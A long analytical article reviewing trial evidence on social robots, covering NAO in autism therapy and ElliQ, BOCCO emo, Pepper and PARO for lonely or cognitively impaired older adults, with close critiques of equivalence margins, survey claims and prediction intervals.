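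The child and the robot take turns on a touchscreen to choose favourite things, sort pictures into categories or continue a pattern. The turn-taking score depends only on whether the child keeps their hands off the screen during the robot's turn, so a child who puts every picture in the wrong category can still get full marks.

The project chose these skills because other skills build on them. Children learn words partly by looking at whatever an adult is naming, learn a great deal by copying, and need to take turns to hold a conversation.

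### The DREAM trial in the clinic

*Robots for Autism Therapy* (Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati) reviews 304 studies from 2001 to 2024. The early studies mostly used short, highly structured sessions in laboratories or clinics, while more recent projects, such as a Yale study in families' homes, have run for longer. Large randomised trials are rare, but *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, December 2025) reports two from the DREAM project.

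In the clinic trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years attended 12 sessions, two a week. Four sessions were for assessment and eight were for training. Each training session lasted about 45 minutes, for a total of about six hours. The researchers randomly assigned the children to do the exercises with either NAO or a human partner, so both groups got the same tasks and similar attention.

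David and colleagues found equivalent outcomes in the two groups and higher engagement with the robot. DREAM's *Tasks for social robots (supervised autonomous version) on developing social skills* (2019) gives an earlier, detailed account of the same trial, and its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. It reports 70 children randomised and 66 analysed, with an average age of 4.7.

The main outcomes were the three trained skills. Each attempt scored 1 if the child did what the exercise required and 0 if not. According to the trial's registration in trials.co's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, clinicians rated how well the child performed with the "play partner", either the robot or the human. A child in the robot group could therefore score higher by getting better at copying NAO without getting better at copying people.

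Two broader measures did not depend on the play partner. One was the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a standard set of activities during which a clinician looks for signs of autism. The other was a questionnaire about social communication that parents filled in.

It is doubtful that the trial was fully blinded. The registration lists the principal investigator, the research team and the data analyst as unaware of each child's group, but DREAM reports that the research team learned each child's group and then told the parents. A clinician who scores a child's attempts to copy a robot can also see the robot, and so can tell which group the child is in.

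### Testing for equivalence

David and colleagues call the outcomes equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they do not, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. A trial with three children in each group would rarely find a significant difference between any two therapies, so failing to find one would not show that the therapies are equally good.

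In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a difference they are willing to ignore, which is called the equivalence margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Small trials tend to fail this test because their intervals are wide.

The DREAM team set the margin at 0.80 standard deviations in either direction before analysing the results. The table gives the differences at the final assessment. Positive numbers mean better results with the robot.

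| Skill | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval | Within ±0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.05 | −0.45 to 0.56 | Yes |
| Joint attention | 0.04 | −0.47 to 0.56 | Yes |
| Turn-taking, sharing preferences | −0.09 | −0.60 to 0.42 | Yes |
| Turn-taking, continuing patterns | −0.34 | −0.86 to 0.17 | No |
| Turn-taking, sorting pictures | −0.425 | −0.93 to 0.09 | No |

None of these five differences is statistically significant, so an ordinary analysis would have treated them alike. The equivalence test shows that the evidence is weaker for patterns and sorting, where the robot may have been worse by more than the margin. DREAM's claim of equivalence for turn-taking depends on averaging the three turn-taking tasks, because the interval for that average falls just inside the margin.

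The margin is also generous, since 0.80 is a large effect by the usual convention, though DREAM describes it as the limit of a medium one. If the children with human partners had finished 0.8 standard deviations ahead, about 79% of them would have done better than the average child in the robot group, a difference most parents would want to know about.

With a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, none of the five results would show equivalence. For imitation and joint attention, however, the intervals would exceed the margin only in the robot's favour, so there is reasonable evidence that NAO was not worse than a human partner by half a standard deviation. A trial with a margin of 0.3 would need about 86 children in each group, even if both groups had the same average score at the end.

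Equivalence to standard therapy is also evidence that a robot helps only if the standard therapy works. Neither group clearly improved at joint attention, so matching human training doesn't show that NAO teaches this skill. The children with human partners also started with better joint attention, and the researchers had to adjust for this.

Both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking and showed fewer signs of autism on the ADOS and the parents' questionnaire. But every child received therapy, so the trial can't separate the therapy's effect from ordinary development or practice with the tests. According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), the researchers would like a future study to include an untreated group.

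### What equivalence is worth with a therapist in the room

DREAM reports large differences in engagement in the robot's favour. Children looked at NAO's face more than at the human partner's, smiled more and spent more time sitting at the table. They did not learn measurably more with the robot in eight sessions, although the project had reasoned that greater motivation would help them learn faster. On two of the turn-taking tasks, the estimates leaned towards the human partner. Some of the extra attention may have gone to the robot itself rather than the exercise.

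Engagement could still matter if it keeps children interested over the months or years that behavioural therapy usually takes, but the attendance figures offer little support for this. Of the 34 children assigned to a human partner, 26 finished the full protocol, compared with 18 of the 36 assigned to the robot. Similar proportions (21.2% and 24.2%) left before the halfway point.

A robot that taught as well as a person could be very useful if it needed less staff time, because intensive behavioural therapy is expensive and many autistic people never receive it. David and colleagues see robots as a way of reducing the human workload, but the clinic trial did not save any staff. Both groups had a therapist at the table. NAO took over the repetitive lines that a human partner delivered in the comparison group, but the robot group needed a second therapist to supervise the software.

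The result would be more useful if one therapist could supervise several robots at once, or if a classroom assistant with little training could run the session. The trial tested neither arrangement. It also doesn't justify leaving a child alone with a robot, because a human prompted the child after repeated failures and could correct the robot's mistakes. For now, a clinic's best reason to buy a robot is that many children enjoy the sessions more. Their parents were no happier with the therapy, however. All parents in the human-partner group reported high satisfaction, compared with 91.7% in the robot group.

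### The trial in schools and therapy centres

The other DREAM trial used a simpler, portable set-up meant for schools or homes. David and colleagues describe 63 children with an average age of 5.9, who had five sessions and outcomes equivalent to those of standard treatment. According to DREAM's 2019 account, 79 children were randomised at ten special education and therapy centres in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Two of the five sessions were assessments, and the other three were training sessions of about 30 minutes each, or about an hour and a half in total.

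According to the 2019 account, "standard treatment" in this trial meant that the comparison group continued their regular therapy and schooling while waiting two weeks for their turn with the robot. They did not do the exercises with a human partner. The robot group also continued their regular therapy and schooling. If this account is right, equivalence means that adding three robot sessions to a child's usual therapy made little difference. That would be unsurprising after 90 minutes of training, but it is not evidence that a robot can replace a therapist. The 2019 analysis also looked only for differences between the groups and set no equivalence margin.

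Joint attention and turn-taking improved by similar amounts in both groups. Imitation improved more in the robot group, but that group had started with lower scores and finished ahead only after the researchers adjusted for this. The children showed this gain with a human partner in the final assessment, which makes it more useful than a higher score with NAO. Parents rated the robot group's social skills higher at the end, but teachers saw no such difference. The parents were not blinded, and the teachers probably weren't either.

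Twelve children, seven of them in the robot group, stopped early because they had difficulty following the instructions or became very distressed during the first assessment or training session. The simpler robot set-up will not suit every child in a special school, even for half an hour.

### Other trials, with and without a human teacher

Most other trials are smaller, and many compare a robot with no extra teaching. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* summarises one by So and colleagues (2020) with 23 children aged 4 to 6. Twelve acted out short plays with NAO robots and human experimenters in 45-minute sessions over nine weeks, while eleven stayed on a waiting list. A month after the last session, the children who had done the plays drew other people's attention to things more often and showed more play directed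 at others. Their parents also reported fewer social difficulties. However, the waiting children had no drama lessons, so acting with adults might have helped just as much without the robots.

*People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* describes a programme using the NAO robot for 30 autistic children with intellectual disabilities. The children learned to recognise and then copy about twenty gestures, such as nods and salutes. They did better than a group without the robot training and, immediately after the programme, outperformed typically developing children of the same age. However, they had just practised a set of gestures, which gave them an obvious advantage in a test of gestures.

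In Yun and colleagues' trial, eight children trained with a robot and seven with a human assistant, using identical procedures, according to the abstract reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour therapists. This is the right comparison, but with only 15 children, the 95% confidence interval around an effect size extends about one standard deviation in each direction. Even if both groups had done equally well, the trial could not have shown equivalence within DREAM's generous margin.

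Some trials with a human-delivered comparison have favoured the robot. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that Marino and colleagues randomised 14 children to ten group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, with or without NAO, and that social and emotional skills improved more with the robot. NAO supplemented the therapist rather than replacing them. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, a larger Dutch trial by van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021), also tested a robot as an addition to therapy.

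*Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2025) compared a robot programme with a similar programme from a human therapist and with a control group. Hedrih's *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (2025) reports that communication and social interaction improved more in the robot group than in either of the others. This conflicts with the clinic trial by David and colleagues, in which the robot's advantage was limited to engagement. The programmes differed, so a robot may help more with some kinds of teaching than with others, but another team would have to repeat Chung's result to make that convincing.

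Researchers in Genoa have used robots to teach theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and beliefs of their own. Their main trial used iCub, a child-sized humanoid. *Simulating social cognition*, an entry in the ISRCTN public trial register, describes a design in which children aged 5 to 9 role-play with help from either the robot or a human, and assessors are blinded. According to a machine-written summary of *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction*, the robot-assisted therapy significantly improved social cognition. Significance alone doesn't show how large the improvement was, or how much of it a human helper could have produced.

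The trial had a crossover design, in which each child receives both treatments, one after the other. This helps small trials because researchers can compare the same child's results under each treatment. The design works best for treatments whose effects wear off, but a child who learns in the first period that other people can be wrong will still know it in the second, whichever treatment comes next.

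The same institute tried Cozmo, a cheap toy robot, in a pilot crossover trial with 14 children. Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *Sally and… Cozmo?*, used it to act out false-belief tasks. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must work out where Sally will look when she returns. Children improved more at theory of mind and at recognising emotions after the robot sessions than after standard therapy alone. But the robot sessions specifically rehearsed false beliefs, so unless the standard therapy did too, the extra practice could explain the better theory-of-mind scores. A therapist also controlled Cozmo throughout.

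### The dispute over treatment goals

In these trials, a child counts as improved if the child behaves more as the researchers intended. Many autistic adults, and some researchers, object that therapy with such goals can train children to conform without improving their lives.

Eye contact is the most disputed goal. Many autistic people find that it is uncomfortable or makes listening harder. A child who learns to make eye contact anyway may look more attentive while taking in less. Autistic people often call this masking, and many describe it as exhausting. Critics also point out that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, so training only the autistic child treats a shared difficulty as the child's fault.

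This objection applies more strongly to some of the robot research. After its account of Yun's trial, Behaviorist Book Club suggests that therapists set up a robot station for eye-contact drills and count the trials per minute, which is very close to what the critics have in mind. The DREAM trials did not teach eye contact, but the clinic trial counted looking at the partner's face as a sign of engagement, so a child who listened while looking at the table would have seemed less engaged. Unusual eye contact also counts as a sign of autism on the ADOS, so a child's score can improve because the child has learned to look less autistic.

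Joint attention and imitation are easier to defend as goals. A child who can get a parent to look at a toy or a sore knee is better able to get what they want. But the DREAM exercises trained children to follow the robot's attention rather than to direct anyone else's. A study by So and colleagues measured how often children drew other people's attention to something, which is closer to communication that serves the child.

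Therapists can partly answer the critics by choosing communication goals together with families. *Applying an F-words lens to planning intervention for a child with autism* (Paleg, 2026) follows an autistic girl with low muscle tone and very flexible joints over five years, up to the age of eight. The F-words are a framework for planning children's care around family, friends and fun, among other things, as well as physical function. Paleg used it to plan treatment with the family, and judged the results partly by accounts from the girl, her father and her grandmother. A single case, most of it reconstructed afterwards, can't show that this approach leads to better outcomes. But it shows that a therapist can ask an eight-year-old what she thinks of her treatment, which an ADOS score doesn't measure.

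Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that David and colleagues also consulted parents, teachers and children when they designed their trials. That gave families some influence over the programme, but every child in the clinic trial trained the same three skills, and only the difficulty varied from child to child.

Choosing goals with the family does not fully answer the objection either, because parents may want their child to seem less autistic, and a four-year-old cannot easily disagree with them. A therapist who takes the objection seriously could use the robot to help the child practise asking for things, refusing them and showing them to others, while letting the child look wherever they like.

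## Companion robots for older adults

A therapist sat at the table in the DREAM clinic trial, and care staff usually hand residents the robotic seal PARO. A companion robot for an older person who lives alone has no such help and must hold its owner's interest for months. Some US states already subsidise these robots through public health-care programmes, according to *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026).

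### How ElliQ works

Most talking devices wait for a command, but the tabletop robot ElliQ often speaks first. According to Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, a camera and a microphone register what is happening in the room, and software chooses when to speak and what to suggest. The software takes account of the time of day, the owner's interests, the mood of earlier conversations and how the owner responded to past suggestions. It might therefore offer a quiz after breakfast to someone who usually agrees to one then. ElliQ also plays music, leads relaxation exercises, gives health reminders and connects video calls to relatives. Robotics 24/7 adds that it remembers what users tell it, so it could ask on Thursday about a hospital visit that its owner mentioned on Monday.

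Intuition Robotics, the maker, does not disclose the details of this software and updates it every three or four weeks, so any trial of ElliQ tests a product that keeps changing. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) reports that the company built generative AI into a new version in January 2024. The data behind the company's best-known claim predate that version.

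Many owners seem to like a robot that speaks first. When Intuition Robotics (2022) asked users which behaviours created a sense of companionship, users ranked questions about their wellbeing first and greetings second. But the prompts come several times a day, and Broadbent and colleagues report that some owners were surprised or annoyed by them. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots intrusive, rude or patronising.

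### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is a lack of contact with other people, which an observer could measure. A person can see nobody for a week and be content, or live in a busy care home and feel lonely.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions about how often a person has feelings such as lacking companionship, with four answers from "never" to "always". Total scores run from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more loneliness. To measure isolation, researchers can ask how often the person met or phoned friends and relatives in the past month.

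A robot might make someone feel less lonely without bringing them any more human contact. It might even increase their isolation, if they phone their friends less because they have the robot to talk to. Researchers can't detect either problem from loneliness scores alone. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people. Twelve measured loneliness, but none measured social isolation with a validated scale.

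### The claim that ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%

In August 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95% in a state pilot. The industry body ICAA repeated the figure in its headline, *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), but noted that the data were unpublished. The August announcement described a pilot with more than 800 people, but a month later Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 New Yorkers had received a robot and that the state planned to deploy 834. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the 95% came from 107 people who had owned ElliQ for at least 30 days.

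The company published a nearly identical figure from a larger survey that included some of the same people. In *The Results Are In* (2023), Andruszkiewicz reports that ElliQ presented the survey to 278 people who had used it for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who completed it, 95.9% said the robot made them less lonely. That is about 166 people, or 60% of the 278 people asked.

Even if every answer was accurate, the figure would mean that 95% of respondents felt less lonely by some amount, not that loneliness fell by 95%. If everyone's score on the UCLA scale fell from 45 to 44, 100% of them would be less lonely, but they would be nearly as lonely as before.

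Broadbent and colleagues give a lower figure for what appear to be the same 173 people. In their paper, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot made them less lonely, which is about 138 people, or half of those asked. The company's higher figure probably includes people who agreed only somewhat. The figure for quality of life depends on the cut-off in the same way: 74% chose one of the top two answers, "better" or "very much better", and counting "somewhat better" as well raises the share to 90%. D. Skuler is a co-author of the paper, and Dor Skuler is the company's chief executive.

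Among everyone asked, the share who felt less lonely could be anywhere from 60%, if none of the 105 people who did not answer felt less lonely, to 97%, if all of them did. The lower end is more plausible than it would be in a postal survey because the people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not. The survey also excluded anyone who stopped using ElliQ in the first month. The robot itself presented the questions, and people may be reluctant to tell a companion that it has not helped.

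The survey had no baseline score, so nobody knows how lonely respondents were before ElliQ arrived. Someone who had never been lonely could still agree that the robot was good company. Respondents had registered with ElliQ more than nine months earlier on average, so they may not have remembered accurately how they felt before.

The survey also had no comparison group of similar people without a robot, so it could not show how much of the change was due to ElliQ. People may accept a companion robot when they are at a low point, and some would feel better nine months later without one. Fortune interviewed a New York widow who wondered whether she "could have made it" without ElliQ after her husband died. When she fell in her TV room, the robot detected her call and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter. She may be right about how much it helped her, but ten months had passed since the death,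 and grief often eases in that time. Owners' contact with the case managers and other staff who introduced the robot may also have contributed to the change, as may the receding of the pandemic during the pilot.

Two descriptions make the survey sound more rigorous than it was. Andruszkiewicz calls the people surveyed "a randomized group", and Demaitre's article refers to "randomized controls". The company may have chosen the participants at random, but Broadbent and colleagues describe no control group and write that randomised trials are still needed.

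The survey shows that many people who keep ElliQ like having it. The New York users interacted with it more than 30 times a day, six days a week. These are good signs of engagement, but they don't show how much lonelier the same people would have been without the robot.

### A completed trial with no published results

*Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is a randomised trial of ElliQ in people aged 70 and over who lived alone, run by Baycrest, a care centre in Toronto, with a partner in San Francisco. According to the registry entry, the researchers planned to give half the participants ElliQ for eight weeks while the other half waited, and to test both groups before and after. This would have supplied the baseline and comparison group that the company's survey lacked. The first group would also have returned the robot and taken the tests again nine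 weeks later, which could have shown whether any benefit lasted.

The registry lists the trial as completed, with 54 participants instead of the planned 100. No results appear to have been published, and in July 2024 Broadbent still described a randomised trial as the next step for ElliQ. The missing results do not show that ElliQ failed, but they warrant caution because disappointing trials are more likely to go unpublished. With 27 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the effect size would extend about half a standard deviation in each direction, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

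Baycrest's trial could also have provided evidence about cognitively vulnerable users, because it accepted people who scored as low as 18 on the Mini-Mental State Examination. Scores below about 24 on this 30-point test of memory and thinking usually suggest impairment, so some people with mild dementia could take part. The Lady Davis Institute registered another potentially useful trial but withdrew it before it began. It would have compared a humanoid robot called Grace with usual treatment among 74 lonely people in long-term care, with blinded assessors.

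### Randomised trials at home

The best evidence on loneliness among older people living at home comes from Japan. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomised 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo. The researchers excluded people with cognitive impairment. Participants were 82 on average, and 94% of those who finished were women. For four weeks, one group had BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, and the other received nothing.

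On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is a small effect, about 0.3 standard deviations. The robot group began with an average score of 41.2, which is 21.2 points above the scale's minimum, so 3.1 points is about 15% of the largest possible fall. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful.

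Wellbeing also improved 1.9 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 0 to 25, but the confidence interval only just excluded zero (0.1 to 3.7). Depression did not clearly change. Participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives before the trial, and this barely changed in either group. The estimated difference between groups was 0.1 contacts (confidence interval 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more). So the robot seems to have made people slightly less lonely without increasing their contact with friends and relatives, though the confidence interval for contacts is wide enough to include a loss of one in five.

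BOCCO emo's replies were also written by people. Participants left voice messages, and trained operators worked in shifts around the clock to write sympathetic answers for the robot to speak aloud. Relatives could send messages through it too. Participants exchanged messages with the robot 5.5 times a day on average, and some said knowing a human had written the words made the conversation feel authentic.

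Murayama and Takase's trial is weak evidence about automated robots. They argue that their results probably apply to such robots too, because users of automated robots describe similar experiences, and they may be right. But a lonely person who can get a kind reply from a human at any hour may feel better whether the reply comes through a robot or by telephone. A control group that received the same operators' messages by telephone would have shown what the robot added. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness.

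A larger trial found no significant benefit from a robotic pet that could not hold a conversation. Pollak and colleagues enrolled 220 older patients at a hospital in Westchester County, New York, during the pandemic. They gave 107 a robotic pet and 113 usual care after they went home. *The impact of a robotic pet on social and physical frailty* (2023) reports that the groups did not differ significantly after 30 days in depression, cognition, physical frailty or social frailty (a shortage of social contact and support). The trial did not measure loneliness, so it does not directly contradict the Japanese result.

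The overall comparison in *Effect of a Robotic Pet on Social and Physical Frailty* (2022) showed no effect. The abstract leads with a more encouraging result, that cognition improved among people who said they enjoyed their pet. This result is less reliable because enjoyment was not randomised. People whose thinking cleared as they recovered from their hospital stay may have been better able to enjoy a robotic cat.

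*Social frailty in community-dwelling older adults*, a later review, suggests that a month was too short and that participants needed advice on how often to use the pet. The short duration could matter for social frailty, which changes slowly. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of effect on mood, since the Japanese trial also lasted four weeks and found a small improvement in wellbeing.

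In a smaller trial, robotic pets did seem to improve mood. Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports that Albert and colleagues enrolled 50 older people and their caregivers, giving half the older people a robotic cat or dog. Over four weeks, positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in the group with pets and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in the other group. Negative emotions did not differ between the groups. The caregivers, who knew which participants had a pet, supplied all the ratings.

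Albert's team noticed that even people who seldom played with the pets showed them to visitors and talked about them. A stuffed animal might start the same conversations, and the researchers suggest using one as the comparison in a future trial. The large Australian trial of PARO compared the working robot with a switched-off one and found no clear advantage in mood for the working robot.

### Trials in care homes

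*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the humanoid robot Pepper in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Pepper's software chose what to say, so this trial comes closer to testing automated conversation than the Japanese trial does. Residents had the robot in their own rooms for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to it, play games, watch videos or call relatives.

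One version of Pepper began with information about the resident's English, Indian or Japanese culture, and might ask an English resident about football. The other version began with general guesses. A third group had no robot. The table gives average scores for the 33 residents who finished. Emotional wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100 (higher is better) and loneliness from 8 to 32 (lower is better).

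| Group | People | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper with cultural information | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Pepper without it | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups, but wellbeing did, whether the researchers compared the residents without a robot to the first group or to both robot groups together. Most of the difference in wellbeing arose because it fell by 15.2 points among the ten residents without a robot, while it rose by only 6.3 points in the better of the two robot groups.

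Ordinary care does not explain why residents became so much unhappier in two weeks. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some may have felt disappointed when others received a robot and they did not. If so, part of the robot's apparent benefit came from the trial making residents without one unhappier. Chance is another possible explanation, since two or three people having a bad fortnight can greatly change the average for a group of ten. Wellbeing was also the only one of twelve measures to differ significantly.

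Pooled results from care homes look much better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Yen and colleagues, cited by Murayama and Takase, combined eight randomised trials among residents of long-term care and found large reductions in both depression and loneliness. Depression improved more when residents used the robots in groups and when the programmes lasted longer. But group sessions also bring residents together, so the robots may account for only part of the improvement.

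There is less evidence on loneliness than the number of trials suggests. Murayama and Takase identify only three randomised trials of robots for loneliness in care facilities. Two of them, with the robot dog AIBO and the robot seal PARO, found reductions, and the third was the Pepper trial. The difference in the PARO trial was 7 points on the UCLA scale, more than twice the difference in the Japanese homes. Care-home residents may benefit more from a robot, but the AIBO and PARO trials had only 26 and 40 participants, and small published trials often overestimate effects.

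### Normal cognition and dementia

Most of the evidence on talking companions comes from people with normal or nearly normal cognition. Murayama and Takase used insurance records and home visits to exclude people with cognitive impairment. In the Pepper trial, researchers asked staff about each resident's cognition and then excluded another twelve people, mainly because of apparent memory problems. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn against applying their results to people with severe dementia. Pollak's team tested cognition, but it is unclear how many participants were impaired. Albert's trial included 24 people with dementia, but its robots did not talk.

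Satake and colleagues likewise restricted their review to older people without cognitive impairment, although a few participants may have had mild problems. On average, loneliness was 0.35 standard deviations lower after people used a device than before (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This estimate does not include a comparison with a control group, and none of the studies had blinded assessors. For software without a robot body, the improvement was 0.27. That figure is direct evidence about conversational software, but it comes mostly from voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and only one of the 17 studies used a large language model.

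Results will probably differ for people with dementia. Someone who has forgotten about the robot in the kitchen may be frightened when it speaks. A reminder to call a daughter is little use to someone who can't follow the steps for making the call. On the other hand, ElliQ would respond to a story told six times in an afternoon without the impatience a tired relative might show.

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, conclude that robots help people across cognitive profiles. They pooled 19 studies and found that loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, with no significant difference between people with and without cognitive impairment. But the estimate of that difference is very imprecise. The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations larger for unimpaired people, with a confidence interval from 0.32 larger for impaired people to 0.91 larger for unimpaired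 people. Impaired people could therefore benefit more than others or not at all.

Their comparison provides even less evidence about talking robots. Only five of the 19 studies included people with cognitive impairment, and four of those used robotic animals. The fifth used the humanoid robot NAO with 15 nursing home residents and had no control group.

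## What the pooled trials predict for a new setting

A care home deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know both its average effect and how much that effect varies between places.

Kim and Jeon estimated both in one of the broadest reviews of the field. They found 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 people, including older people with dementia, autistic children, children in hospital and people recovering from strokes. They could pool results from 20 of the reports. In the table, positive numbers favour the robot.

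| Outcome | Trials (people) | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Certainty (GRADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
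| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 (151) | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

Only the confidence interval for neuropsychiatric symptoms excludes zero. All seven prediction intervals include it.

Some of these averages combine very different situations. In one of the stress and pain trials, the humanoid robot NAO lowered a stress hormone in children at an emergency department by 2.36 standard deviations. In another, researchers put healthy children under stress, and the children's positive mood fell more with a robot than without one (g = −0.52). An average of these results predicts little about either situation. The cognitive results combine three trials that found no significant difference in older adults with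 a trial in which a robot helped stroke patients notice the neglected side of their surroundings (g = 1.13).

The six trials of neuropsychiatric symptoms are more alike, since all their participants had dementia and lived in residential care. Four of the six also supply all the data on agitation, so the two results are not independent.

### Calculating the prediction interval

The confidence interval for neuropsychiatric symptoms extends about 0.405 on either side of the average effect. With six trials, that distance equals 2.571 standard errors, so the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average effect, is 0.405 / 2.571, or about 0.158. The between-study variance, 0.088, measures how much the true effects differ from one trial to another. Its square root is about 0.3, so a typical trial's true effect lies about 0.3 above or below the average.

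A new care home faces both kinds of uncertainty, so the calculation adds the two variances:

0.44 ± 2.571 × √(0.088 + 0.158²) = 0.44 ± 0.86

The prediction interval therefore runs from −0.42 to 1.30. On a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the robot could leave residents of a new home anywhere from about 4 points worse to 13 points better.

Most of this width comes from differences between trials. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the interval would run from −0.14 to 1.02, so it would still include zero after more trials of the same mixed kind. For agitation, the between-study variance is only 0.018. If that estimate held over many more trials, the prediction interval would narrow to 0.06 to 0.58, which excludes zero. But four or six trials are too few to estimate this variance well.

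The trials also used different robots and questionnaires, so some of the variation may not come from differences between care homes. A manager who has already chosen a robot may therefore face less uncertainty than the interval suggests.

### What this means for a care home

If we take the figures at face value, the robot will probably improve symptoms in a new home, even though the prediction interval includes zero. There is about an 88% chance of some improvement and about a 75% chance that the true effect is at least 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. There is about a 12% chance that the robot does nothing or makes symptoms worse.

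One reason these odds are too optimistic is that the trials mostly compared robots with usual care. For example, from the large Australian trial by Moyle's team, Kim and Jeon used the comparison of the PARO seal with usual care, not with a switched-off PARO. The odds therefore show how likely a robot is to do better than no extra activity, which a soft toy or a visitor might also do.

The other reason is that a prediction interval cannot correct an error that all the trials share. Suppose that staff who hope for success score the robot group 0.2 standard deviations too favourably in every trial. This would not make the results vary more between trials, so the interval would be the same width but 0.2 too high. The chance of a real benefit in a new home would be about 75% instead of 88%.

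A home that wants to reduce agitation or other symptoms should therefore not count on a robot to do it, and Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use. A manager who still wants to try one has a much cheaper option than PARO. *Socially assistive robots for people with dementia* (Yu, Sommerlad and colleagues, 2022) lists PARO at about $6,675 and a Joy for All cat or dog at about $125. The Joy for All pets produced the largest effect among the six trials, though that trial had serious weaknesses, and nothing in the pooled results justifies paying about 50 times as much for PARO. The home could alternate weeks with the pet and weeks with another activity, and keep the pet if residents do better or clearly enjoy it.

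### How fragile the one significant result is

Kim and Jeon repeated the analysis of neuropsychiatric symptoms six times, leaving out a different trial each time. The result remained significant only when they left out the Madrid trial by Valentí Soler's team, which had found no effect on total symptom scores. When they left out any one of the other five trials, the confidence interval included zero, with p-values from 0.051 to 0.095.

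Going from six trials to five raises the multiplier from 2.571 to 2.776, which widens the interval even if the average barely changes. Without the American PARO trial by Petersen's team, for instance, the average falls only from 0.44 to 0.40, but the interval becomes −0.11 to 0.91. This interval includes zero, which doesn't mean that the benefit has disappeared. The result with all six trials was already close to the threshold (p = 0.04), and there are too few trials to settle whether there is a benefit.

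A more basic problem with Petersen's trial is that it is unclear whether participants got better or worse. The published table gives the change in anxiety (score after minus score before) as 2.5 points with PARO and 0.55 without it. Taken literally, these figures mean that anxiety increased more with the robot. The abstract also says that scores increased in the treatment group, but the paper concludes that PARO reduced stress and anxiety. Kim and Jeon treated the figures as improvements and flagged the ambiguity. If that reading is wrong, they counted one of their six trials as showing a benefit when it showed harm.

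### Why some other reviews look more favourable

One earlier review, by Yu and colleagues, found no significant effect of PARO on any outcome. Their estimate for overall neuropsychiatric symptoms was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.29), based on three comparisons with usual care. Kim and Jeon's estimate is higher partly because they included the Joy for All trial and counted scales of agitation and anxiety as measures of neuropsychiatric symptoms.

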